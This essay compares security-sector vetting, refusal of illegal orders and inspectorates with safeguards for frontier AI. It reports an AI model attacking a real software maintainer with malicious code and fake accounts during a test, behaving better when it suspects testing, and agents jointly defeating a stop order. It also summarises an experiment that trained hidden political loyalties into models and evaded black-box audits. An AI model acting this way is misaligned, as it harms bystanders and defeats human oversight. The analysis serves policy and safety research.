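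Even ESI, the mission's harshest critic, credits it with an important part in transforming the Bosnian police. Afterwards, they solved about 60 per cent of crimes, and three-quarters of people felt safe walking near home after dark. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from vetting, because the UN had also sent up to 2,027 foreign officers to monitor and train the local ones.

### Liberia's new army

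The United States paid the contractor DynCorp to build Liberia's new army, and DynCorp also had to disband the old one. McFate, who designed the programme, writes in *Building Better Armies* that this was the first time in 150 years that one country had hired a company to raise another's army, and calls the programme a qualified success. Former rebels and soldiers could apply if they had no record of human rights abuses, the defence minister told the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. Few records had survived the war, so investigators also questioned people who knew the applicants, and published applicants' photographs so that witnesses could object.

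By 2009 Liberia's new army had about 2,000 soldiers. IPS News (2009) put the cost of planning, recruiting, vetting and training at up to $250 million, or $125,000 per soldier. Recruits had to wait between joining and training, partly because vetting took so long. *Refresher Course Prepares AFL Drill Sergeants for Newest Recruits* (Bahret, 2013) reported that more than 770 Liberians applied for fewer than 150 places in a later intake, so the army could turn people away.

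Liberia vetted its new army through reappointment, and circumstances made this unusually easy. No applicant had a job to lose, so no one could sue to get it back. About 15,000 UN peacekeepers guarded the country while it had no army, and there were plenty of volunteers. The process was weaker after soldiers joined, and careful checks on recruits' past conduct did not settle how the army would treat civilians or its own men. IPS News reports that the defence ministry abruptly dismissed 17 alleged ringleaders of unrest without any formal inquiry. In August 2014, soldiers enforcing an Ebola quarantine in Monrovia fired on a crowd, and a 15-year-old boy died.

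### Ukraine's police

Ukraine had no such foreign guard. After the 2014 revolution, the government decided to replace the Soviet-style militia, which had beaten protesters, with a new National Police. Officers from the old force went through re-certification in 2015 and 2016. The interior minister, Arsen Avakov, said that 5,257 of them, or 14 per cent of the former militia officers, were dismissed. If that percentage is right, the commissions screened about 37,500 people. Interfax-Ukraine's *Police attestation completed, 26% of police commanders dismissed* reports that about 4,400 officers were promoted and a similar number demoted.

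The process affected the top ranks most. In Kyiv, 80 per cent of senior managers lost their posts, compared with 13 per cent of all officers, according to Ukrinform's *Dekanoidze*, an interview with the head of the police. That fits the UN advice to start with senior managers, who can do the most to block a reform.

Avakov predicted that very few would return through the courts. By November 2017, courts had reinstated 2,100 officers, about 40 per cent of those dismissed. The head of Kyiv's administrative court told the Ukrainian News Agency that 90 per cent of the officers who sued had won, because the commissions had broken the rules on re-certification.

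*Why courts are restoring fired police officers en masse* blames the leaders of Ukraine's interior ministry for a flaw in the new police law that left judges no choice but to reinstate officers. The ministry had moved militia officers into the new police before testing them. Because they were already serving officers when they were tested, the state could dismiss them only on the grounds and through the procedures in the ordinary police law. Ukraine had wanted a reappointment, in which officers had to earn a place, but legally it had carried out a review of serving officers.

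We can therefore learn little from the court cases about whether the officers were corrupt, because a judge who finds that a commission lacked the power to test someone doesn't need to decide whether it was right about him. In Bosnia, innocent officers stayed out because no court could hear their cases, whereas officers in Ukraine had a real appeal, and some who deserved dismissal probably came back because officials had prepared the law badly.

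### Staff who can copy or change a model

At a frontier AI developer, the sensitive posts are those with access to a model's weights or its training. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Someone who can alter the training could give the model a hidden loyalty. Security agencies that use AI have staff in similar positions, but the agencies already investigate people before granting access to secrets and have the legal authority to do so. Vetting can still fail, as Edward Snowden had a clearance when he copied the NSA's files in 2013.

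Developers choose their own staff and their own checks. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI's staff had found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the Justice Department's announcement. Prosecutors say that cameras showed the engineer near the room, which he was not authorised to enter, and that a bag he left elsewhere contained a similar device. He is presumed innocent, and the defence has asked the public to withhold judgment. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that officials believe the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. TechSpot's *OpenAI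 employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights.

If the charge is true, vetting on entry probably would not have helped. The engineer joined in July 2025, and no one has reported anything in his earlier career that a background check should have caught. To the extent that vetting worked in Bosnia, it was because abusers had left witnesses and records. Someone whom a foreign intelligence service recruits after they join a company leaves no such evidence for entry vetting to find. A search of the room exposed the recorder.

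Spies are also much rarer at an AI developer than abusers are in a post-war police force. Suppose 2,000 people at a developer have access to the model weights or the training process, and two of them intend to steal or sabotage something. The screening from the earlier example, which catches 80 per cent of the guilty and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, would on average catch one or two of them and flag about 100 innocent people. Dismissing everyone flagged would be absurd, and would hurt the company more than similar dismissals would hurt a police force, because people with these skills are hard to replace.

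It makes more sense to use vetting to decide who gets access, and to limit what any one person can do with that access. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to require a second person's approval for access to its model weights. If changes to training required the same approval, anyone who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty would need an accomplice. The company might then move a wrongly flagged engineer to other work while it investigated, which would be far less harmful than ending the engineer's career.

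### Political screening

Reports of the arrest soon turned to the engineer's nationality. Forlini (2026) identifies the engineer as a Saudi national near the top of *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*. A developer that responded by keeping foreigners away from its models would repeat the error of Bremer's first order, which treated membership of a group as evidence of conduct. The policy would exclude a large share of the field's researchers and miss any American who sold secrets for money.

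Officials can also use government screening against critics. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, lost his security clearance in 1954 after opposing a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. The board that heard the case found him loyal but still voted against him, and his lawyers could not see some of the evidence. The US government annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

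In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The same order suspended the clearances of other people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked, though most of them had nothing to do with the dispute.

If the state had to clear everyone who works on frontier models, it could put pressure on an AI developer by denying clearances to its staff. The threat would be especially useful in a dispute like the one over Anthropic's contract, since a company that refused the Pentagon might find that its best engineers could no longer work on its models. Appeals offer little protection. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying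 a clearance. Staff could usually challenge the procedure but not the judgement, which is roughly the reverse of what the UN guidance recommends.

Leaving vetting entirely to the companies isn't safe either, because managers who wanted a model loyal to themselves would be unlikely to screen out engineers willing to build it. Under an arrangement closer to the UN guidance, the law would list the posts that need vetting and the conduct that disqualifies people, such as theft of secrets or undisclosed payments from a foreign government. The company or the state would investigate, and an independent panel with access to classified material would hear appeals on the merits. California law already forbids employers to control their workers' political activities, which is more explicit than any safeguard in the federal clearance system.

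### What a model would have to pass

A model has no career to lose and no legally protected political opinions, so testing its loyalties is not objectionable in the way testing a professor's is. The difficulty is agreeing on which answers should pass. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". A government that sets such criteria alone could call a model biased for refusing to help with surveillance. It is easier to defend a narrower test of whether the model secretly serves anyone. People can then disagree about the model's politics while knowing whose instructions it follows.

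Vetting an AI model by asking it questions may reveal little, as a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has shown. In July 2026 the institute ran a hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted.

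The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published in October. When researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Yet telling it that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks. The model would have passed an interview but failed in practice, much as a soldier may recite the rules of engagement and then ignore them.

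That need not mean the model was lying. Answering a question about harm and pursuing a goal through many steps are different tasks, and training may affect one more than the other. Either way, vetters should give more weight to conduct than to answers. Conduct can also mislead. Newer Claude models attacked less often but wrote more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from behaving better when they think they are being tested.

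### Audits for hidden loyalties

A hidden loyalty is harder to find than a general willingness to misbehave, because it may appear only in rare circumstances. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could catch one. They trained each of three sizes of Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, to favour a particular politician. The model encouraged violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

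The training material included about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, the circumstances were right and the model encouraged the user. In others, the circumstances or the politician differed slightly and the model refused, which taught it not to reveal its loyalty. The model showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, at most 2.5 per cent of those with the wrong circumstances, and at most 1 per cent of those with the wrong politician.

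The researchers then audited the models from outside, without looking at their inner workings. They questioned them directly, wrote the opening words of a confession for the model to continue, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They also used Petri, an automated auditor that plays out whole scenarios. They varied how much the auditor knew:

| What the auditor knew | How often the hand-written probes exposed the loyalty |
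|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | Never |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | Never |
| The circumstances that trigger the loyalty | Never |
| The politician it serves | Between 0 and 17 per cent, depending on the method and model |

Petri did no better at telling the disloyal models from the originals. When the auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, Petri often brought out the disloyal behaviour, but the smallest original model also gave answers that looked loyal to the politician in 70 per cent of its audits. An auditor relying on that evidence alone could have failed a model that nobody had tampered with.

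The models were small, and each method got only 30 answers per model at each level of auditor knowledge. A method that worked one time in 20 would have about a one-in-five chance of finding nothing in 30 tries. But every method found nothing at every model size until the auditor knew whom to suspect, so a few chance successes would not have changed the overall result much.

An auditor could in principle test one model for every possible beneficiary and trigger. With 100 beneficiaries, 50 triggers and 20 audits of each pair, that would take 100,000 audits, and the search would fail if the true beneficiary weren't on the list. Investigators vetting people narrow their search with outside information, as the UN did in Bosnia with evidence from the Hague tribunal. For a model, this might mean finding out who paid for the training, who had access to it and who would gain.

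The training records gave better results. The researchers had another AI model read 100 random conversations from each set of training data and rate how worrying each one was. When one in eight conversations was planted, five of the seven rated most worrying were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three rated most worrying was. That is a weak signal, but a single planted conversation is enough to start an investigation, and reading a sample takes little effort.

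A model could be easier to vet than a policeman in this respect, because a developer can keep everything it used to train a model, while nobody has a complete record of what an officer did in the war. But the developer owns those records, and managers who had ordered a hidden loyalty trained into the model could leave the relevant ones out. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may learn to disguise training data so that no single example looks suspicious. They expect that examining a model's internal activity may work better than questioning it, though they did not test this. An outside vetter would need a legal right to examine both the training records and the weights.

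### How long a pass lasts

An officer rarely changes much in the month after passing vetting, but a model may, because its owner can train it further at any time. In the same experiments, fewer than 900 training examples were enough to make a model praise the politician every time it saw a set phrase. The subtler loyalty took tens of thousands of examples, which is still a tiny amount compared with the original training.

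A certificate for a model should therefore apply to one exact set of weights. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, lets a customer check that it received the model that passed. The certificate should lapse after any further training. Developers release new models every few weeks, so vetters would have to repeat their work constantly or fall behind, and a certificate for the public version would not cover one that a developer had adapted for an intelligence service. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, which is the right schedule. But because the department runs these tests itself, they protect it from the supplier without protecting the public from the department.

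The fingerprint also doesn't cover the instructions and tools that a customer adds. An agency could instruct an honest model, in text that users never see, to report on anyone who criticises the director. Vetters would have to check the system as the agency runs it.

Vetting 10,000 officers takes 10,000 investigations, but one good audit covers every copy of a model, so it would be worth spending far more on that audit than on vetting any single person. However, a mistake in the audit also affects every copy. The screening in the earlier example left 100 abusers scattered through the police force, and they would find it hard to act together. Suppose that one model does the work of 10,000 officials, and that its audit has a 1 per cent chance of missing a hidden loyalty. The average number of disloyal workers is again 100, but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of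 10,000, all serving the same person. An agency can reduce this risk by splitting sensitive work between models from developers that share neither staff nor training data, so that a single missed loyalty does not affect all of the work.

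## The people in the chain of command as a check

Vetting determines who may serve in a force. The people who serve are also a safeguard, because a leader who wants to use the force illegally needs many of them to help. People have to draw up the arrest list, hand out the weapons, drive the trucks and guard the prisoners, and any of them can refuse, work slowly or tell a journalist. Security sector reformers seldom give this safeguard a name, but several of their usual measures strengthen it.

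On the night of 3 December 2024, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something much worse, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an article by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The officers only had to delay the troops until enough members got into the building to vote against martial law, which they did by 190 to 0, about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it.

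### The duty to refuse

Armies punish disobedience, so soldiers need to know which orders they can safely refuse. Courts and lawmakers have mostly settled on obviously illegal ones. In October 1956 Israeli border police imposed an early curfew on a group of Arab villages, with orders to shoot anyone found outside. Many villagers were away in the fields and had not heard about the curfew. In Kafr Qasim the police killed nearly 50 people on their way home, while officers in most of the neighbouring villages, under the same orders, let latecomers through. The military court that convicted eight of the killers held that a soldier must disobey an order when its illegality flies over it like a "black flag".

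South Africa's 1996 constitution also forbids members of the security services to obey a manifestly illegal order. Under German law, a soldier who ignores an order that violates human dignity is not guilty of disobedience. The OSCE's 1994 code of conduct requires states to teach soldiers the laws of war and to tell them that they are personally accountable. Training and codes of conduct matter because a conscript who first considers refusing an order while standing at a roadblock will probably do whatever the sergeant says.

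The standard deliberately leaves out doubtful cases. If every lieutenant could weigh the legality of every order, officers would in effect be making policy, which Feaver's "right to be wrong" rules out. A soldier who only suspects that an order is illegal can question it, report it to a military lawyer or ask for it in writing, which takes time and creates evidence.

### South Africa's merged army

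Soldiers are more likely to refuse an order to use force against people they regard as their own. Mixed recruitment uses this tendency by drawing a force from all the groups it might one day face.

In 1994 South Africa merged seven forces into one: the army of the apartheid state, two liberation armies, and the armies of four "homelands", which the apartheid government had treated as separate black states. Turner (2015), in *Working with the Enemy*, attributes the outcome to how the ANC bargained. The ANC's armed wing was smaller and worse equipped than the old army, so the ANC gave the old generals a part in designing the new force. As the ANC's legitimacy grew, it gained the upper hand. The merger plan had three phases: bring everyone in, demobilise those who would not stay, and then cut the force to an affordable size.

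The merger was difficult, with disputes over training, literacy, language and race. But the old state forces never mutinied, even though defence spending fell from 4.3 per cent of national income in 1990 to 1.6 per cent in 1998. Turner considers this remarkable, and it is, given how much the white officer corps stood to lose.

No president gave the mixed army an illegal order on that scale, so the absence of a mutiny doesn't show that it would have refused one. Serving together didn't remove the mistrust either. In 1998 the army chief, Georg Meiring, who had also led the old army, gave President Mandela an intelligence report that alleged a coup plot and named former liberation fighters. A judicial inquiry found the report baseless, and Meiring left his post early. A former commander from the ANC's armed wing replaced him. The following year a lieutenant from the other liberation army shot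 several white colleagues dead at a base in Bloemfontein.

### Dividing force between rivals

Rulers who don't trust their army often build a second force to watch it. This practice, called counterbalancing, divides armed power between the army and bodies such as a presidential guard or a militarised police, which report to the government outside the army's chain of command. Charles Taylor's Anti-Terrorist Unit in Liberia was one such force.

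Political scientist Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with other security forces, but that these rulers do not face fewer attempts. Creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. A later book uses data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*).

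De Bruin also looks closely at sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. Members of a presidential guard expect a new regime to disband or demote them, so they have a reason to fight back. She found that this mattered more to the success of counterbalancing than the difficulty of plotting among commanders of separate forces, who rarely meet.

The finding about new attempts is less certain. Leaders who already fear a coup may be more likely both to create a guard and to face an attempt, and De Bruin acknowledges that the data can't rule this out, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. The kind of force also seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of an attempt, while presidential guards and militarised police had no significant effect. An armed counterweight also makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil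 war.

Counterbalancing protects whoever is in power, lawfully or not. De Bruin's research concerns traditional military coups rather than self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes more power, as Yoon tried to do. In a self-coup, a guard loyal to the leader makes things worse. In January 2025 Yoon's security service physically blocked investigators who had come to arrest him.

### Burundi before and after 2015

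Burundi combined mixed recruitment with a divided security sector, and a political crisis tested both in 2015. For decades a mostly Tutsi army had dominated a country where about 85 per cent of people are Hutu. The Arusha peace agreement of 2000 required the army to be half Hutu and half Tutsi, to prevent both genocide and coups. ConstitutionNet's *The review of constitutionalized ethnic quotas in Burundi* describes the bargain behind the quotas as "security for the minority and democracy for the majority".

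International Crisis Group's *Burundi* (2017) describes how the army was built and later broke apart. A later deal gave the largest Hutu rebel movement, the CNDD-FDD, 40 per cent of command posts. To reach a target of 25,000 soldiers, half of them Hutu, the government demobilised 41,000 members of the old army and 15,500 former rebels between 2004 and 2008. Peacekeeping in Somalia helped keep the rest content, because a soldier earned $800 a month there and $40 at home. Serving together also reduced prejudice. Soldiers just young enough to avoid compulsory retirement and stay in the mixed army later behaved with less prejudice than those just old enough to be retired.

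In April 2015 Burundi's President Pierre Nkurunziza, of the CNDD-FDD, announced he would run for a third term, and protesters filled the capital. The police repressed them violently. The army stayed neutral, and some soldiers stood between the police and the crowd. Foreign donors had trained both institutions, and a month earlier a Dutch programme had paid for "ethics competitions" between police stations on the lawful use of force. Recruitment probably explains more of the difference than training does. The government had not applied the ethnic quotas in the police or enforced them strictly in the intelligence service, and had filled both with its allies from the civil war.

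On 13 May some officers went further and tried to overthrow Nkurunziza. One leader, Godefroid Niyombare, was a popular figure in the president's party, and another, Cyrille Ndayirukiye, came from the old army. International Crisis Group suggests that integration made this alliance possible by letting former enemies get to know each other. The trust that lets officers refuse an order together may also let them stage a coup, which is what reformers most want to prevent.

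The coup failed within two days. Digital Journal reported that about 150 members of the battalion accused of leading it went to jail and perhaps 300 others fled with their weapons. The intelligence service arrested soldiers, some of whom disappeared, and supporters and opponents of the third term assassinated each other's officers. Between 600 and 2,000 soldiers deserted, or 2 to 8 per cent of the army. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Burundi* reports that a UN inquiry concluded the government persecuted Tutsis mainly because it suspected them of opposition, not because of their ethnicity, though officials sometimes treated being Tutsi as proof of opposition.

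The quota formally survived this. The high command remained ethnically balanced, but soldiers described some of its Tutsi members as "bit players" whom the president had chosen for loyalty. The former rebels had already built a second, unofficial chain of command that led to a former intelligence chief and the presidency, and it decided many promotions. From 2016 the government took only 40 per cent of recruits from the Tutsi minority.

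Quotas elsewhere in the state are under review. The Egmont Institute's *Mission Accomplished?* concludes that they made ethnicity matter less in politics, although the ruling party evaded and weakened them over time. In October 2026, Iwacu's *Région Centre/Gitega : Des décennies de discrimination systémique* reported that many Burundians still wanted to keep them.

Mixed recruitment therefore worked for a while in the army, the only institution where recruits were actually mixed. Nkurunziza got around it by using the police and intelligence service, and then by controlling promotions in the army. A quota for the ranks can't stop a leader from promoting only loyal soldiers.

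### If a leader no longer needs people

All these safeguards depend on the leader needing people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would end this dependence in three ways. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that everyone else trusts. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

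These dangers can reinforce one another. Suppose the head of an AI company replaces its engineers with obedient AI and tells it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. No engineer is left to object. Those models help design military systems that inherit the loyalty, and the army buys those systems.

People do obey terrible orders, however, which suggests that replacing them with AI might weaken this check only a little. In July 1942, before a massacre of Jews at Józefów in occupied Poland, the commander of a German police battalion of about 500 men offered to excuse those who didn't feel able to take part. About a dozen stepped forward at first, and the battalion shot about 1,500 people that day.

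This is strong evidence against relying on the conscience of the average soldier. But even rare refusals can matter if a plan needs many people. Suppose a coup needs 50 people, each with a one-in-20 chance of stopping or exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only five people, the chance falls to 23 per cent. Real people don't decide independently, since they copy their comrades and plotters pick their friends, so both figures are too high. The overestimate is probably larger for the smaller group, because five loyal friends are easier to find than 50.

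Coup plotters also run the risk, which the killers at Józefów did not, that another armed unit will try to stop them. De Bruin's evidence suggests that soldiers often resist a coup because they would lose their positions if it succeeded, a motive that doesn't require much courage or virtue.

AI could more plausibly replace staff in desk work than in combat. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 to watch 16 million people, and much of their work was reading, filing and summarising, which current models can do. American forces have reportedly used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president and for targeting in the war with Iran, as Forethought's policy article notes, but people still gave the orders and did most of the fighting. Forethought's report on coups says that full replacement needs AI far beyond what existed in 2025, but that a coup would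 not need a fully automated army, because past plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep the rest from intervening.

Hidden loyalties are technically possible, as the experiments on auditing models showed, but nobody has found one in a system that a government uses.

Some exclusive access already exists, for defensible reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted their findings about encryption, and an executive order gives parts of the US government up to 30 days with new frontier models before other trusted partners get them. But several developers made similar progress on encryption at about the same time, so none had the capability to itself. That protection would disappear if the government merged the leading developers into one project, so Forethought advises against this unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

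### Whether machines would refuse more reliably

On one view, replacing soldiers with law-abiding AI could make coups harder. Soldiers can be pressured into obeying an illegal order by the threat of a court martial or of harm to their families, but these threats don't work on a model. If its developer trains it well, it will also refuse illegal orders equally firmly at any hour.

The argument has merit, but it depends on who trains the model. At Kafr Qasim and in the villages nearby, several officers received the same order, and most did not carry it out. Copies of one model would probably have done the same thing in every village, whether that was letting everyone through or killing them. A president who wants to replace 500 reluctant officers also has to do it in public, whereas a technician can change a model's instructions in an afternoon.

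It is also hard to specify what a model should refuse. South Korea's constitution lets presidents declare martial law but does not let them obstruct the National Assembly. A model told to follow the law and the commander-in-chief might have accepted the 2024 declaration as valid and helped to seal the Assembly building. In Forethought's military scenario, a country in crisis hurriedly deploys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. Plotters could also use AI to write legal justifications good enough to convince another AI.

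Refusing too much is also dangerous. An air defence system that stops during an attack to consider a point of law is outside civilian control too. A possible compromise, based on the black flag standard, is for a model to refuse a short list of flagrant abuses, report doubtful orders and otherwise obey. The list might include stopping a legislature from meeting, switching off oversight records and inserting a hidden loyalty into an AI system. Forethought suggests, more speculatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens.

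### What could take the place of staff

Engineers and officials already use simple versions of most of the proposed substitutes, but no government is known to have adopted the full versions.

| Substitute | Already in use | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Models that follow the law | Developers train models to refuse some harmful requests | A legal duty on government AI to put the law above instructions |
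| Tamper-resistant records | Software firms use linked logs that reveal alterations | Complete logs of government AI use, open to outside overseers |
| Several independent suppliers | The Pentagon has contracts with four developers | A rule that no single supplier's systems could carry out a coup |
| Several authorising officials | Missile launch crews and Anthropic's controls on model weights need two people | Joint approval for large groups of autonomous weapons, with a possible court veto |

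Developers have gone furthest with the first. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should not help anyone seize illegitimate power, partly because using AI in place of people removes the check that people provide when they refuse to take part. But a company can rewrite such a document, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Supporters of another proposal, law-following AI, want to train government systems to obey the law and not only their instructions. They still have to work out which laws should count and how a model should judge whether an action would probably break one.

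Records are technically the easiest check to build. In a linked log, each entry includes a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry breaks every later link. If a court or parliamentary committee holds a copy of the latest fingerprint, the agency can't secretly change earlier entries. However, government contracts with AI companies often require the supplier to keep no data, according to Forethought's policy article. A log also helps only after the event, and only if someone with the authority to act reads it.

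Buying AI models from several suppliers is a software form of counterbalancing, and De Bruin's findings suggest that it may be weaker than the human form. Rival forces resist coups mostly because their members fear for their jobs, and AI models have no jobs to lose. Separate suppliers would make it harder to take over every system at once, but in De Bruin's cases a similar barrier to plotting mattered less than the fear of losing jobs. The companies might want to resist, but Anthropic told a court that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Any resistance would have to come from the models' training or from the officials who run them.

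Requiring several officials to approve an order puts people back in the chain of command, but the check can be weak, as the American nuclear rule shows. Two officers must act together to launch a missile, but the president alone may order the launch, and their role is to carry it out once they have confirmed that the order is genuine. For autonomous weapons, the second person would need the right to refuse and a post that the first person can't take away. Officials would also have to review the AI systems in combination, because *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) shows, with a small model worked out by hand rather than an experiment, that agents approved one at a time can jointly defeat a lawful order to stop.

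### Keeping people in the chain

An army could also keep more people than it needs. Suppose it has 10,000 armed drones. If each officer may command at most 20, a general has to go through 500 officers to use them all. If one console controls all 10,000, the general needs one operator or none. Forethought proposes limiting how many drones each officer commands as one way to stop a single person from controlling enough weapons for a coup.

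The rule would add salary costs and slow the military down, and an enemy without such a rule might react faster. Forethought's policy article acknowledges that safeguards can slow adoption, and favors those that don't reduce military strength much. Burundi's experience also suggests that 500 officers would be little protection if the president chose them all. They would need varied backgrounds, and someone other than the president would have to control their promotions.

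A chain of command with fewer people also has fewer witnesses. Commanders who had received Yoon's orders later testified about them, and in April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him from office. Logs could supply some of that evidence, but they cover only what passes through the system, whereas the commanders could also describe what Yoon had told them by telephone.

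## Inspectorates and ombudsmen

Logs are useless if nobody reads them, and witnesses often keep quiet until someone with authority asks. Security sector reformers therefore set up inspectorates, standing bodies with a legal right to enter a security institution, see its records, investigate and report. Parliaments depend on them because most members lack both the time and the clearance to go through an agency's files.

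### Four kinds of inspector

People use the word for four different jobs:

- An inspector general works inside a department or agency and looks for waste, crime and abuse. The Pentagon's has more than 1,500 staff and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.
- An independent complaints body, often called an ombudsman, sits outside the agency and investigates what members of the public say its officers did to them.
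- An expert intelligence reviewer checks secret work against the law. People rarely complain about surveillance they don't know about, so someone has to look without waiting for a complaint.
- A temporary outside monitor checks that an institution carries out an agreed set of reforms, and then leaves. A federal court had one watching the Los Angeles police from 2001 to 2009.

All of them need much the same things to be effective:

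1. Access without notice, to people and records as well as buildings.
2. Their own staff, whose careers don't depend on the agency.
3. Secure funding, which the agency can't cut.
4. Protected tenure, so that nobody can dismiss the inspector for an unwelcome finding.
5. The right to publish, with cuts only for genuine secrets.
6. A duty on the inspected body to answer each recommendation and explain any refusal.

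Unannounced inspections put pressure on more commanders than announced ones do. Suppose inspectors can visit 10 of a country's 200 detention centres each year. If they arrive unannounced, every commander has to assume they could come tomorrow. If they give a month's notice, the ten commanders they visit have time to prepare, and the other 190 know that no visit is imminent.

Inspectors can discover abuse but can rarely punish anyone. Publishing their findings and requiring a response matter because they bring the abuse to the attention of people who can punish it.

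### Northern Ireland's police

About 3,600 people died in Northern Ireland's conflict between the late 1960s and 1998, including 302 officers of its police force, the Royal Ulster Constabulary. Only about 8 per cent of officers were Catholic, in a population that was more than 40 per cent Catholic, and many nationalists regarded the force as the other side's army. The 1998 peace agreement left proposals for police reform to an independent commission under Chris Patten, a former British cabinet minister. More than 10,000 people came to its public meetings. Its report, *A New Beginning*, made 175 recommendations in September 1999, including a smaller force, a new name, and equal recruitment of Catholics and non-Catholics for ten years.

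The reform divided oversight among three bodies. The Policing Board, with ten politicians and nine independent members, appoints the chief constable, sets priorities, and questions the chief in public. The Police Ombudsman handles complaints. An Oversight Commissioner, who had no say over policy or complaints, checked whether the government and the police were carrying out Patten's recommendations.

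The office of the Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland opened in November 2000. Maurice Hayes, a retired official who later sat on Patten's commission, had proposed it in 1997, when police still investigated complaints against police. The Ombudsman serves a single seven-year term and so has no reappointment to seek. The office has its own investigators, who can arrest officers, search premises and seize evidence. The chief constable must give the office any documents it requires, and it can open a case without a complaint. It receives roughly 3,000 complaints a year.

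Nuala O'Loan, the first Ombudsman, tested these powers almost at once. In August 1998 a bomb in Omagh had killed 29 people, one of them pregnant with twins. O'Loan reported in December 2001 that the police had received warnings beforehand, that intelligence officers had kept relevant material from the detectives on the case, and that the chief constable's leadership had been seriously flawed. The chief constable, Ronnie Flanagan, angrily rejected the report, and the officers' association went to court but later dropped the case. The Policing Board, then three months old, agreed unanimously on a response that included bringing in a senior detective from England. O'Loan's findings led to action because the board had the power to order this, which she lacked.

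Nuala O'Loan, the Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland, reported in 2007 that police intelligence linked informants to ten murders and that handlers had protected the informants. Some retired senior officers refused to help with her inquiry, and she could not compel them. The same gap in an inspector's powers over former staff would matter at an AI company, where people change jobs often.

The Oversight Commissioner's work was more routine but very effective. Tom Constantine, a former head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, took the post in 2000, and Al Hutchinson, a former Canadian police officer, succeeded him. They turned each recommendation into measurable indicators, sent evaluators to check the evidence for each one, and published the results in 19 reports. By the last report, in May 2007, the authorities had completed 140 of the 175 recommendations, or 80 per cent. The unfinished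 ones included a new police college.

That method suited a reform with a fixed list, and it made stalling visible. The reform also had strong political backing. Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, refused to take its seats on the Policing Board until 2007, which gave the British government a reason to continue the reform for years after the report. The share of Catholic officers rose to about 30 per cent by 2011, mainly because of the recruitment rule and with little contribution from inspectors.

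### The dispute over the Ombudsman

Hutchinson became Police Ombudsman in late 2007. In 2011 the office's chief executive, Sam Pollock, resigned and alleged that government officials had interfered in its work. Northern Ireland's criminal justice inspectorate, led by Michael Maguire, investigated and found that the office had lost some of its independence in cases from the conflict. Staff had removed criticism of the old police from reports without recording why. Maguire recommended that the office stop work on these cases until it had fixed its procedures. Hutchinson left in January 2012, well before the end of the seven-year term, and Maguire became the next Ombudsman.

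The Ombudsman still had all the same legal safeguards, including the single term, the investigators and the right to documents. In the terms used for parliaments, the Ombudsman still had authority and ability but had failed in attitude. The failure came to light because a senior insider resigned publicly and a separate inspectorate had the right to examine the Ombudsman.

The office again became willing to criticise the police, and then the courts and parliament reduced its powers. In 2016 Maguire reported collusion between police officers and the loyalist gang that had murdered six men in a pub in Loughinisland in 1994. Retired officers sued. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that an Ombudsman may set out evidence but may not declare that officers committed crimes, because they have had no trial. The ruling is fair to the officers, but it means that a family may read a long account of wrongdoing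 that does not say who was guilty. An act of the British parliament then ended the office's investigations into the conflict from May 2024.

### South Africa's inspector of spies

On paper, South Africa's Inspector-General of Intelligence is stronger than the Ombudsman. The constitution requires the office, two-thirds of the National Assembly must approve the appointment, and by law no service may withhold information from the Inspector-General on any ground.

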